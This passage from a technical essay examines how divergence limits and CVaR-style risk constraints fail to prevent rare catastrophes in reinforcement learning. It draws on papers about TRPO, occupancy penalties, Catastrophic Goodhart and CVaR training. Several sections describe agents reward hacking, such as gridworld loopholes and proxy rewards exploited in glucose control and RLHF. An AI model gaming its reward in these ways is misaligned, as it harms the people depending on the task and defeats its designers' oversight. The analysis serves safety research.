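For two outcomes, the chi-squared divergence is (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)), where p and q are the probabilities of one outcome under the agent's policy and the trusted policy. It grows quickly when q is tiny, whereas total variation distance depends only on the difference between p and q. The maximum ratio is the largest factor by which any outcome has become more likely, rather than an average.

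The table gives the highest probability that each measure allows when its limit is 0.1. The limit on the maximum ratio applies to its logarithm. The last row reverses the order of the KL divergence, so the weights are the trusted policy's probabilities.

| Measure | Action taken 50% of the time | Rupture at 1 in a million | Rupture at 1 in a trillion | Rupture at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 60% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
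| KL, new from trusted | 72% | 1 in 84 | 1 in 210 | 0 |
| Chi-squared, new from trusted | 66% | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 3.2 million | 0 |
| Logarithm of maximum ratio | 55% | 1 in 900,000 | 1 in 900 billion | 0 |
| KL, trusted from new | 71% | 1 in 11 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 11 |

The same numerical limit has different effects under different measures, so the first column matters as much as the others. Limiting the logarithm of the maximum ratio to 0.1 keeps ruptures at almost exactly the trusted rate, but it also stops the agent from raising a common action from 50% to 56%. Quantilizers, which choose at random among the better-scoring actions of a trusted policy, also limit this ratio. Chi-squared seems to offer the better trade-off here, because it leaves nearly as much room as KL to change common actions but allows about 1/38 as many ruptures. It still allows one rupture in 3,200 episodes, which is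 more than 300 times the trusted rate.

The protection a KL divergence limit gives depends on the order of the two policies. If the divergence is weighted by the trusted policy's probabilities, an event that the trusted policy never produces has a term of zero in the sum, however common the event becomes under the agent's policy. The limit then no longer rules out such events, and ruling them out was the strongest argument for using a divergence limit.

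### A mean over states where the theory has a maximum

Training algorithms such as CPO also use KL limits to keep each update close to the previous policy. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, introduced the best-known method, TRPO. Their theorem starts from an estimate, L, of the new policy's return, which assumes that the new policy visits the same states as the old one. The true return satisfies

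$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ L(\pi_{\text{new}})-\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot|s)\big),$$

where ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state, measured here in return instead of cost. If an update raises the right-hand side, it must also raise the true return.

The theorem uses the maximum divergence because a new policy may visit states that the old one rarely reached, where the estimate could be badly wrong. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty coefficient is about 40,000ε, and Schulman and colleagues note that a penalty this large would make the steps very small. A hard limit on the maximum would avoid that but require one constraint for every state, which they call impractical. They therefore limited the mean divergence over the states that the old policy visits, and described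 this as a heuristic.

In experiments on simulated locomotion and Atari games, limiting the mean divergence and limiting the maximum divergence gave similar returns. This similarity is expected, because states that the agent almost never reaches hardly affect the mean return, so it provides little evidence about rare harm.

Later, *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and then Achiam and colleagues proved bounds on the change in return that need only the mean divergence. The mean is therefore a principled choice for expected return or expected cost, although the ε in the CPO bound still contains a maximum over states.

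A limit on the mean divergence between two policies does not limit the maximum divergence. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a simple case. Let one context occur with probability p, and let the two policies diverge by 1 nat there and not at all elsewhere. The mean divergence is then p, which can be arbitrarily small, while the maximum stays at 1. At the plant, suppose the controller reaches dangerously high pressure on one step in a million, and the old policy opens the wrong valve one time in a thousand when it does. A new policy that always opens the wrong valve in that state diverges from the old one by 6.9 nats there, which adds only 0.0000069 to the mean. With a step size of 0.01, that is less than a thousandth of the mean divergence allowed in one update.

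Long sequences weaken the classical guarantees further. Li and colleagues consider a response of 4,096 tokens (the pieces of text a language model writes one at a time), with a maximum divergence of 0.0001 nats per token. The classical bound on the error in L is then 1,677, although the reward lies between 0 and 1. Their own bounds reduce this to 8.2, or to 4.1 with extra information about total variation, but both still exceed the maximum reward. Their method drops a sampled response from training if the divergence exceeds a threshold at any token. It can only check contexts that appear in the sample, so it will almost always miss a context that occurs once in a million responses.

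The popular algorithms PPO and GRPO use a looser constraint in place of the divergence limit. They clip the likelihood ratio for only the sampled tokens, as *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The paper also shows that a change to an early token matters more than a change to a late one, because it affects all the text that follows.

Limiting each update doesn't limit the total distance from a trusted policy. One update of 0.01 nats, measured over episodes, can take the rupture rate from one in a million to about 0.16%. A second can take it to about 1%, and a third to 2.7%. Three such updates can lead to more ruptures than a single limit of 0.1 nats on the total distance would allow.

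### Small changes in action, large changes in state

Designers can limit the divergence between the actions of the agent's policy and the trusted policy, or between their occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for using occupancy measures. In their simulation of glucose control for diabetic patients, the true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy reward is higher when less is spent on insulin. One policy usually gave only slightly less insulin than the trusted policy, so its actions looked similar. Over time the small shortfalls added up, and the patient's glucose typically ended far outside the healthy range.

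They prove this as a theorem using an example with four states, A, B, C and D. An agent that starts in A, B or D stays there forever, while one that starts in C can stay or move to D. The true and proxy rewards are both +1 in A and both −1 in B. In C the true reward is +1 and the proxy reward is −1, and in D the true reward is −1 and the proxy reward is +1. The example works for any correlation r between 0 and 1. Here r is 0.5, and three-quarters of episodes start in A or B.

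With a discount factor of 0.99, the trusted policy has a 1% chance of leaving C at each step. The new policy has a 2% chance, so it spends about 50 steps in C instead of 100.

| Discount factor | Chance of leaving C per step | Mean action divergence | Occupancy divergence | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% → 2% | 0.00033 nats | 0.014 nats | −0.083 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% → 0.2% | 0.00003 nats | 0.014 nats | −0.083 |

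As the discount factor approaches 1, the mean action divergence goes to zero while the loss stays the same. The proxy reward rises by as much as the true reward falls, so an agent trained with a penalty on mean action divergence will make the change. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that every penalty that increases with the mean action divergence fails on some version of this example. The result covers all f-divergences, including KL and chi-squared.

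Averaging over time causes much of the problem. For an agent that starts in C, the action divergence summed over the whole episode is about 0.2 nats at either discount factor. More generally, the KL divergence between occupancy measures never exceeds the discounted sum of the action divergences. Designers who limit the sum instead of the mean would therefore notice the change in the example.

The two approaches coincide for a chat model that answers one prompt. If the whole response counts as one action, the occupancy of a prompt and response is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response given the prompt. Both policies receive the same prompts, so the first factor cancels. The KL divergences also match when each token counts as an action, provided one uses the discounted sum. This is because each token is added to the text so far, so the state contains every choice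 the model has made.

An agent in a random environment has no such record. The plant can reach high pressure by many routes, partly by chance, and the pressure reading doesn't show which one it took. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two measures to differ for language models too, once training includes multi-turn conversations or tool use.

One weakness of occupancy divergence is that it discounts late harm. Suppose the trusted policy ruptures the tank at step 1,000 in one episode in a million, and a new policy does so in every episode but is otherwise identical. The KL divergence over whole episodes is 13.8 nats. Between occupancy measures with a discount factor of 0.99, it is only 0.0006 nats, because the steps from 1,000 onwards have a total weight of 0.00004. The chi-squared divergence between the same occupancy measures is about 43, because it multiplies that weight by the probability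 ratio of a million, while KL multiplies it by the ratio's logarithm.

### A bound based on chi-squared

Laidlaw and colleagues also have a positive result, which uses χ², the chi-squared divergence of the new policy's occupancy measure from the trusted policy's. Let R be the true reward and R̃ the proxy, with standard deviations σ_R and σ_R̃ and a correlation of r under the trusted policy. Write G for the new policy's gain in expected true reward over the trusted policy, divided by σ_R, and G̃ for its gain in expected proxy reward, divided by σ_R̃. If the new policy never visits a state-action pair that the trusted policy never visits, then

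$$r\,G\ \ge\ \tilde G-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

To prove this, let Z and Z̃ be the true and proxy rewards, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the trusted policy, and let r be their correlation. The difference Z̃ − rZ is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward, and its variance is 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the trusted policy times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The uncorrelated part can therefore add at most √(1 − r²) times the square root of the divergence to the rescaled proxy reward, and any further gain must come from an increase in the true reward.

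This suggests a penalty of λ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, with λ equal to σ_R̃ times √(1 − r²). The better the proxy, the lighter the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it in five settings. These are the glucose results, as the median of five runs with the best penalty weight for each method:

| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy with no penalty | −599.0 |
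| Trusted policy | −72.6 |
| Action penalty, chi-squared | −74.8 |
| Action penalty, KL | −73.4 |
| Occupancy penalty, KL | −48.9 |
| Occupancy penalty, chi-squared | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

The occupancy penalties recovered most of the possible improvement, while the action penalties did slightly worse than the trusted policy. The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered much less. In the language model experiment, where actions and occupancy coincide, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the trusted policy and 9.16 with no penalty.

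These are good results for the ordinary problem of a flawed reward. But the researchers used the true reward to choose the penalty weights. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that this is impossible when nobody knows the true reward. The scores are also averages over simulated runs, so they are weak evidence about an event that happens once in a million episodes.

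### The correlation that a sample misses

The plant example shows how rare harm affects the bound. Suppose each episode is a single decision. The proxy reward is the value of the product, which varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.1 units. The true reward is the same value, minus 100,000 if there is a rupture. The trusted policy causes a rupture in one episode in a million, regardless of the product's value. Ruptures alone give the true reward a standard deviation of about 100 units, so its correlation with the proxy reward is about 0.1/100, or 0.001.

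Suppose the designers estimate the correlation from 10,000 episodes of the trusted policy. The sample has a 99% chance of containing no rupture. In that case the proxy and the true reward are identical throughout the sample, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the recommended penalty is zero. Training could then move as far from the trusted policy as the proxy reward favours, and the designers would believe they had a proof that the true reward will improve. In the other 1% of samples, a single rupture dominates the estimate and brings the correlation close to zero.

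With the correct value of r, the bound holds but guarantees almost no improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed improvement, measured in standard deviations of the true reward, can't exceed about r/2 times the square root of the divergence. At a chi-squared divergence of 0.1, that is less than 0.02 units per episode. This seems right for a proxy that ignores ruptures, but to calculate it the designers must already know how likely ruptures are and how much they reduce the true reward, which a divergence limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

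A fixed limit on chi-squared doesn't depend on r, so designers could set one and accept ruptures in up to one episode in 3,200. They would still have to measure the divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a second neural network, which learns to tell which of the two policies produced a given state and action. In theory, the network's output grows without limit in states the trusted policy never visits, so the penalty should keep the agent out of them. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained this way still visited such states because the second network had received too little training. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced the visits.

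In the pandemic and glucose simulations, their network flagged no unvisited states. They suggest that it may have been undertrained or unable to detect rare events, and they leave handling such events reliably as an open problem. Their own method trains the agent against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, and it achieved better worst-case scores than the original penalty. But this worst case is unbounded in states the trusted policy never visits, because the correlation is undefined there. They therefore had to exclude episodes that reached such states from the worst-case score and report their share separately.

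### Heavy tails

The plant has one catastrophe of known size. Many real quantities, such as financial returns, have no obvious largest value, and very extreme values occur more often than they would under a bell curve. A quantity is heavy-tailed if F̄(t), the probability that it exceeds t, shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^{at}F̄(t) goes to infinity for every a > 0.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL limit gives no control at all over the mean of such a quantity. Given a heavy-tailed reference distribution with a finite mean, they can construct another distribution with a mean as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the first as small as one likes. The method is to choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, keeping the proportions above and below the threshold unchanged. The values above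 t are all larger than t, so they add at least c to the mean. The cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, −ln F̄(t) grows more slowly than t, so the cost vanishes as t increases. Take a quantity that is always at least 1 and exceeds t with probability 1/t³, which gives it a mean of 1.5, and let c be 10:

| Threshold | Probability of exceeding it, before → after | New mean | KL divergence |
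|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ → 1% | about 16.5 | 0.15 nats |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ → 0.01% | about 16.5 | 0.0024 nats |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁻²¹ → 0.0001% | about 16.5 | 0.00003 nats |

For light-tailed quantities, by contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that a limit on KL divergence also limits the mean, and that the possible increase in the mean goes to zero as the divergence does. For example, if the quantity exceeds t with probability e^{−t} under the trusted policy, raising its mean by 10 requires a divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

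"Catastrophic Goodhart", by Kwa and colleagues, models the reward in RLHF as true usefulness plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an enormous reward with almost no divergence from the trusted model, yet are no more useful than it, because they very rarely produce a response with a gigantic error. If error and usefulness are independent and both light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, then the optimal policy becomes arbitrarily useful as the penalty on divergence weakens. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

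To find out which case applies, they examined two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and for Starling also 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B. The score distributions mostly looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, though Starling's distribution for random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by about 13 nats but gain only about 0.02 in mean reward.

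This is reassuring about those two models, but such a search covers only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a reward based on something like trading profits could well have heavy tails. Designers can prevent the problem by capping the reward, but Kwa and colleagues note that a trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

The paper discusses rewards. Applying its theorem to losses is an inference, but a short one, because the theorem holds for any heavy-tailed quantity with a finite mean. If the trusted policy's losses per episode are heavy-tailed, some other distribution of losses has an enormous mean but a tiny KL divergence from the trusted policy's distribution. This is less alarming than the case of rewards for two reasons. First, the agent must be able to bring about the extreme episodes, which may not be possible in an environment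 governed largely by chance. Second, training must favour those episodes. Training directly favours episodes with extreme rewards, but it favours episodes with extreme losses only if the actions that risk those losses also earn proxy reward.

Switching to occupancy measures doesn't help if the divergence is still KL. Chi-squared helps if the variance is finite, because the mean then can't shift by more than the standard deviation times the square root of the divergence. In the table's example, the chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 to about a billion as the threshold grows. But if the tail is heavy enough to make the variance infinite, chi-squared fails in the same way as KL. For instance, if the probability of exceeding t is 1/t^1.5, the same construction drives the chi-squared divergence to zero.

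### When no penalty weight works

A divergence limit also assumes that harmful policies are further from the trusted policy than helpful ones are. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests this assumption in four small gridworlds, each with a way to earn reward without doing the task. In one, the agent should move a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives a bonus for moving the box down. In another, it should water tomatoes, but a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato.

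For each gridworld they trained three policies: a safe one that learned in a version without the loophole, a hacking one that learned from the flawed reward, and an ideal one that learned from the true reward. They then asked whether any penalty weight λ would rank the ideal policy above both of the others. Let J be a policy's return under the flawed reward and D its occupancy divergence from the safe policy. The weight has to satisfy

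$$\lambda\,D_{\text{ideal}}<J_{\text{ideal}}-J_{\text{safe}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\,(D_{\text{hack}}-D_{\text{ideal}})>J_{\text{hack}}-J_{\text{ideal}}.$$

The first condition keeps the penalty small enough for the real improvement to be worth its distance, and the second makes it large enough to outweigh the extra reward from hacking. Suppose the ideal policy earns 5 more than the safe one at a distance of 2, and the hacking policy earns 20 more than the safe one at a distance of 3. Then λ must be both below 2.5 and above 15, which is impossible.

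Opryshko and colleagues repeated the test with ten random seeds. They made each trained agent's policy stochastic in two ways, by giving better actions higher probabilities (soft) or by taking the best action except for a 5% chance of a random one (near-greedy). The table gives the share of seeds for which a suitable weight existed.

| Policies | Penalty | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
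|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Near-greedy | Square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Near-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In rocks and diamonds, where a switch makes worthless rocks appear more valuable than diamonds, no penalty weight ever worked. The test favours the penalty by letting the weight differ from seed to seed, which designers could not do without knowing the true reward. But it may also understate what the penalty can achieve, because it compares only three policies, and training with a penalty might find a useful compromise between them. Laidlaw and colleagues found such a compromise in a tomato-watering gridworld, where the chi-squared occupancy penalty raised the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17, starting from a different trusted policy.

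The test shows why designers might loosen divergence limits. When a real improvement lies as far from the trusted policy as a hack does, a limit tight enough to block the hack also blocks the improvement. But each increase in the limit allows more frequent ruptures, and at 1 nat, the KL limit allows a rupture in nearly one episode in ten. The test doesn't show that divergence limits let disasters through, because none of these gridworlds contains a rare catastrophe.

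## Limits on the average of the worst outcomes

The plant's two policies have the same mean loss, 0.1 units per episode, although one ruptures tanks and the other only spills product. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the loss over only the worst episodes, such as the worst 1%. It comes from finance, and Hau, Delage and colleagues note that banking regulations have adopted it as a gold standard (*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, 2023).

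CVaR depends on how severe the bad outcomes are as well as how often they happen. A limit on the probability of failure treats a cracked tank and an explosion that levels the site the same if both count as failures, but the explosion raises CVaR far more. Good episodes outside the tail also can't offset bad ones inside it. In Peng and colleagues' example, two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. Their overall mean meets a limit of zero, but the mean over the worse half is 5, which exceeds the limit.

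### Two ways to write CVaR

Let Z be the loss in an episode and α the tail fraction, such as 1%. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, start from the value at risk, the threshold that the loss exceeds in only a fraction α of episodes. CVaR is the mean loss in the episodes that reach or exceed it. Their main result is a formula that doesn't require anyone to find the threshold first:

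$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

As ν rises, the first term grows at rate 1 and the second shrinks at rate Pr(Z > ν)/α. These changes cancel when a fraction α of episodes lose more than ν, so the minimum lies at the value at risk. There, the second term is the mean excess over ν in the worst episodes, and adding ν gives their mean loss. The expression is convex in ν, so a simple search finds the minimum, and an average over sampled episodes can approximate the expectation.

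The 1999 paper assumes that the loss distribution has no jumps. A tank either ruptures or doesn't, so the plant's loss is either 0 or 100,000, and its distribution jumps at both values. Rockafellar and Uryasev dealt with jumps in a later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. If ruptures are rarer than α, the worst fraction α of episodes consists of every episode with a rupture plus enough loss-free episodes to reach α.

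CVaR also has a dual form, which is a maximum over other probability distributions Q for the same episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[Z]\ :\ Q(x)\le \tfrac{1}{\alpha}P(x)\ \text{for every episode } x\Big\}.$$

The mean loss over the worst fraction α of episodes equals the highest mean loss an adversary could produce by multiplying any episode's probability by up to 1/α. If α is 1%, the adversary does best by making the worst 1% of episodes 100 times as likely and removing the rest. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, describe 1/α as a "perturbation budget" and point out that the adversary can only multiply, so an event with probability zero stays at zero.

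A divergence limit can also use this factor as its maximum ratio. If a new policy makes no episode more than 100 times as likely as the trusted policy does, its mean loss cannot exceed the trusted policy's CVaR at 1%.

### The plant at different tail fractions

| Tail fraction | CVaR of trusted policy (ruptures) | CVaR of leaky policy (spills) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the ordinary mean) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
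| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 100,000 | 10 |

At a tail fraction of 1%, CVaR is the same for both policies. The worst 1% of a million episodes is 10,000 episodes. Under the leaky policy, each of these is a spill of 10 units, while under the trusted policy, one is a rupture of 100,000 units and the other 9,999 have no loss. The mean loss is 10 units in both cases.

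The same thing happens with any yes-or-no catastrophe that is rarer than the tail fraction. If the loss is L with probability p and zero otherwise, and p is at most α, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{pL}{\alpha}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[Z]}{\alpha}.$$

Requiring CVaR to be at most d is then the same as requiring the mean loss to be at most αd. This stricter limit on the mean is useful, but designers could set it without CVaR.

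CVaR improves on the mean once the tail fraction is smaller than the rate of common, minor losses. At a tail fraction of 1%, the leaky policy's tail consists entirely of spills, so narrowing it further leaves that policy's score at 10, while the trusted policy's score keeps rising. A CVaR limit of 50 at a tail fraction of 0.1% allows the leaky policy and rules out the trusted one. A limit on the mean can't separate them, because both means are 0.1. The CVaR limit also guarantees a rupture rate of at most one in two million episodes, whatever else the policy does.

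Rockafellar and Uryasev list tail fractions of 10%, 5% and 1% as the usual choices, and none of these distinguishes the two policies. Designers can choose a narrower tail, but then they need to know which outcomes it contains. A sample of 10,000 episodes of the trusted policy will almost certainly contain no rupture, so the estimated CVaR will be zero at every tail fraction. Even if the adversary multiplies the probability of a rupture by a million, the result is still zero because the probability estimated from the sample is zero. Designers who compared the two policies on such a sample would choose the one that ruptures tanks.

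### Entropic value at risk

Entropic value at risk (EVaR) gives the adversary a KL budget instead of a cap on the ratio. For a tail fraction α, Hau and colleagues define it for rewards as the worst mean within a KL divergence of −ln α from the original distribution. For losses, this becomes

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\sup_{Q}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[Z]:\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le-\ln\alpha\big\}=\inf_{t>0}\ \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]}{\alpha}.$$

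A KL limit of 0.1 nats, which allows the new policy to rupture the tank in one episode in 84, corresponds to a tail fraction of about 90%. At that tail fraction, the trusted policy's EVaR is about 1,190 units, so a policy within the limit could have a mean loss nearly 12,000 times that of the trusted policy.

At a tail fraction of 1%, the budget is 4.6 nats. The leaky policy's EVaR is 10, the same as its CVaR, but the trusted policy's EVaR is about 38,000. EVaR is highly sensitive to rare disasters because the adversary can make them much more likely while adding little KL divergence, which is also why KL divergence is a weak limit on a new policy.

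EVaR may be too sensitive to use as a limit. To bring the plant's EVaR at 1% down to 1,000 units, ruptures would have to be rarer than one in 10²⁰⁰ episodes, which in practice means never. If losses are heavy-tailed, EVaR is infinite. Like CVaR, it can also miss rare losses when designers estimate it from data, because a sample with no loss gives an EVaR of zero.

### Training a policy to limit CVaR

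Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, put Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula inside a Lagrangian. Their agent minimises an ordinary expected cost C while keeping the CVaR of a separate safety cost Z below d:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \min_{\pi,\nu}\ \ \mathbb{E}[C]+\lambda\Big(\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-\nu,0)\big]-d\Big).$$

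After each batch of episodes, the algorithm adjusts the threshold ν, the policy and the penalty weight λ, with ν changing fastest and λ slowest. The threshold rises if more than a fraction α of the episodes exceed it and falls if fewer do. Chow and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change would improve.

The policy also has to depend on the cost so far. A small spill can leave an agent with no earlier losses below the threshold, but it would push an agent already at the threshold over it. Chow and colleagues therefore develop a version that adds the cost so far to the state.

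They discount the safety cost in their CVaR problem but not in their limit on failure probability, because "future threats are often as important as the current one". They say the analysis extends easily to undiscounted costs. Designers worried about late harm should use that extension, since discounting can shrink the cost of a late rupture so much that it drops out of the tail.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, estimate CVaR at every step instead of waiting for whole episodes. One neural network predicts the mean Q of the remaining cost, and another predicts its variance V. If the cost follows a normal distribution, then

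$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = Q+\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V},$$

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The fraction in front of the square root is 1.75 at a tail fraction of 10%, 2.67 at 1% and 4.95 at one in a million.

A normal distribution fits the plant's losses poorly. The trusted policy's loss has a standard deviation of about 100, so the formula gives a CVaR of 267 at the 1% level, but the true value is 10. At the one-in-a-million level, the formula gives 495, but the true value is 100,000.

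Yang and colleagues tested their method on a robot that had to reach a goal without entering a danger zone, at a cost of 1 for each step inside. The cost limit was 15. SAC is the underlying algorithm with no cost limit, and SAC-Lagrangian limits its mean cost. These are results from 300 test runs:

| Method | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst 10% | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
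| CPO | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, tail fraction 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, tail fraction 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met the limit on mean cost, but its worst runs were far worse than those of the algorithm with no limit. WCSAC, set to limit the average cost of the worst 10% of runs, brought that average below 15, but its return was somewhat lower.

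The numbers also fit the formula for rare losses. SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost divided by 0.1 is 143, almost exactly its CVaR, so nearly all of its cost came from the worst tenth of runs. The same is true of both WCSAC policies in the table, so their CVaR limit of 15 at 10% amounted to a limit of 1.5 on the mean. SAC-Lagrangian's limit on the mean was ten times as large, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using CVaR and how much from the tighter limit. Running SAC-Lagrangian with a limit of 1.5 would have helped separate the two effects.

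### Learning from a few bad episodes

The usual way to train for CVaR is to run a batch of episodes, keep the worst fraction α and adjust the policy to improve those. With 400 episodes and a 1% tail, only four affect the update. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can slow learning and also cause training to miss good strategies entirely, a problem they call "blindness to success".

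Their example is a maze with a short path and a long one. In 20% of episodes, a guard watches the short path and deducts 32 points on average. The agent loses a point for each step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching the goal. The short path has a better mean score, but the long path has a better CVaR. During standard CVaR training with a 5% tail, the agent took the long path in up to half the episodes of a batch, but those were never among the worst 5%, so it never learned from them. In most updates, the agent had reached neither the goal nor the guard in any of the worst episodes. These episodes all scored −32 points, and without differences between their scores, those updates could not improve the policy.

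Greenberg and colleagues prove that escape from such a tie is very unlikely. If a fraction β of episodes tie for the worst return, and β is larger than α, then the probability of escaping within n updates of N episodes each is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

For a million updates of 400 episodes, with β at 25% and α at 5%, this is less than one in ten million.

Rare catastrophes also make it hard to train a policy to reduce CVaR. A batch of 400 episodes from the plant's trusted policy has a 99.96% chance of containing no rupture. Every loss in such a batch is zero, so the batch gives no signal for reducing CVaR.

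Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. First, training starts with the whole batch of episodes and gradually narrows to the worst ones, so the agent learns from successful strategies early. Second, a sampler learns which conditions lead to bad episodes and produces more of them, such as mazes with a guard who imposes a large penalty. The algorithm gives these episodes less weight to correct for the oversampling. In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when training used both parts.

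Another test of CeSoR used a simulated car following an erratic driver, who braked hard at 0.2% of decisions. With 20 decisions per episode, hard braking occurred in about one episode in 25. At a tail fraction of 1%, CeSoR had a 28% lower CVaR cost than the baselines. Its car kept a greater distance and avoided the rare accidents that the car trained on mean return had.

This is a good answer when the designers know which conditions to vary. The sampler in the driving test could produce more hard braking because the researchers made the driver's braking rate one of its settings. At the plant, it could produce more blocked vents in the same way, but not a fault that the simulator doesn't contain.

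### A shortcut that overstates safety

Standard reinforcement learning finds good policies by working backwards, choosing the best action in the last state, then in the state before it, and so on. This works for means because the mean outcome of an episode is an average of the mean outcomes that follow each possible next state. CVaR can't be averaged across states in the same way, because one state may lead to most of the bad episodes and another to almost none.

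A step-by-step formula correctly gives the CVaR of a fixed policy. In this formula, an adversary shifts probability between the next states, and each state gets its own tail fraction to match. In 2015, Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed using the same approach to choose the policy, by picking the best action for every combination of state and tail fraction. Many later papers built on the idea. Hau and colleagues then showed that it can give the wrong answer, however finely one divides up the tail fractions.

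In their counterexample, an agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability, and the tail fraction is 50%. State B always gives a reward of 10. In state A, the agent can take a safe action that gives 0 or a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The worst half of outcomes average 0 if the agent plays safe and −14 if it gambles, so playing safe is better by this measure.

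The step-by-step method gives a value of 4. When the adversary puts little weight on state A, only the gamble's worst outcomes count there, so the safe action is better. With a lot of weight on A, nearly all of the gamble's outcomes count, and the gamble is better because its mean is 40. The method lets the agent choose after the adversary has set the weights, but a real agent must commit to one policy first.

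These errors always make the tail look better than it is, which is the wrong direction for a safety limit to err. Hau and colleagues add that the errors affect published applications, including motion planning for automated vehicles. A similar formula for EVaR fails even for a fixed policy.

Methods that track the accumulated reward or cost, such as Chow and Ghavamzadeh's, don't have this flaw. But they need an extra state variable with no natural bounds, so exact solutions take a lot of computation. Godbout and Durand also give an example in which no single policy found by the step-by-step method can be best at every tail fraction. They recommend training a policy for one chosen level of risk.

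### Fitting a curve to the tail

If bad episodes are scarce, designers can fit a curve to the ones they have and extend it to worse ones. Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a particular shape. For many distributions, the amount by which a value exceeds a threshold t approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution when t is high enough:

$$\Pr(X-t\le x\mid X>t)\ \approx\ 1-\Big(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

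The scale σ stretches the curve, and the shape ξ determines how quickly large values become rare.

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) builds this into CPO with a method called EVO. EVO collects the episodes whose cost exceeds the mean, fits the curve to the excesses and computes a high quantile from it. It then requires the mean cost plus that quantile to stay below the limit. EVO also replays extreme episodes more often during training. The quantile is strictly a value at risk rather than a tail average, because it marks a point in the tail and does not average the costs beyond it.

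EVO was tested on eight simulated tasks, all with a cost limit of 25. In four, a robot had to reach goals or circle an area without entering danger zones or crossing boundaries. In the other four, a walking or swimming robot had to stay under a speed limit. The baselines were CPO, WCSAC, two methods that add the remaining safety budget to the state (Saute and Simmer), and two Lagrangian methods.

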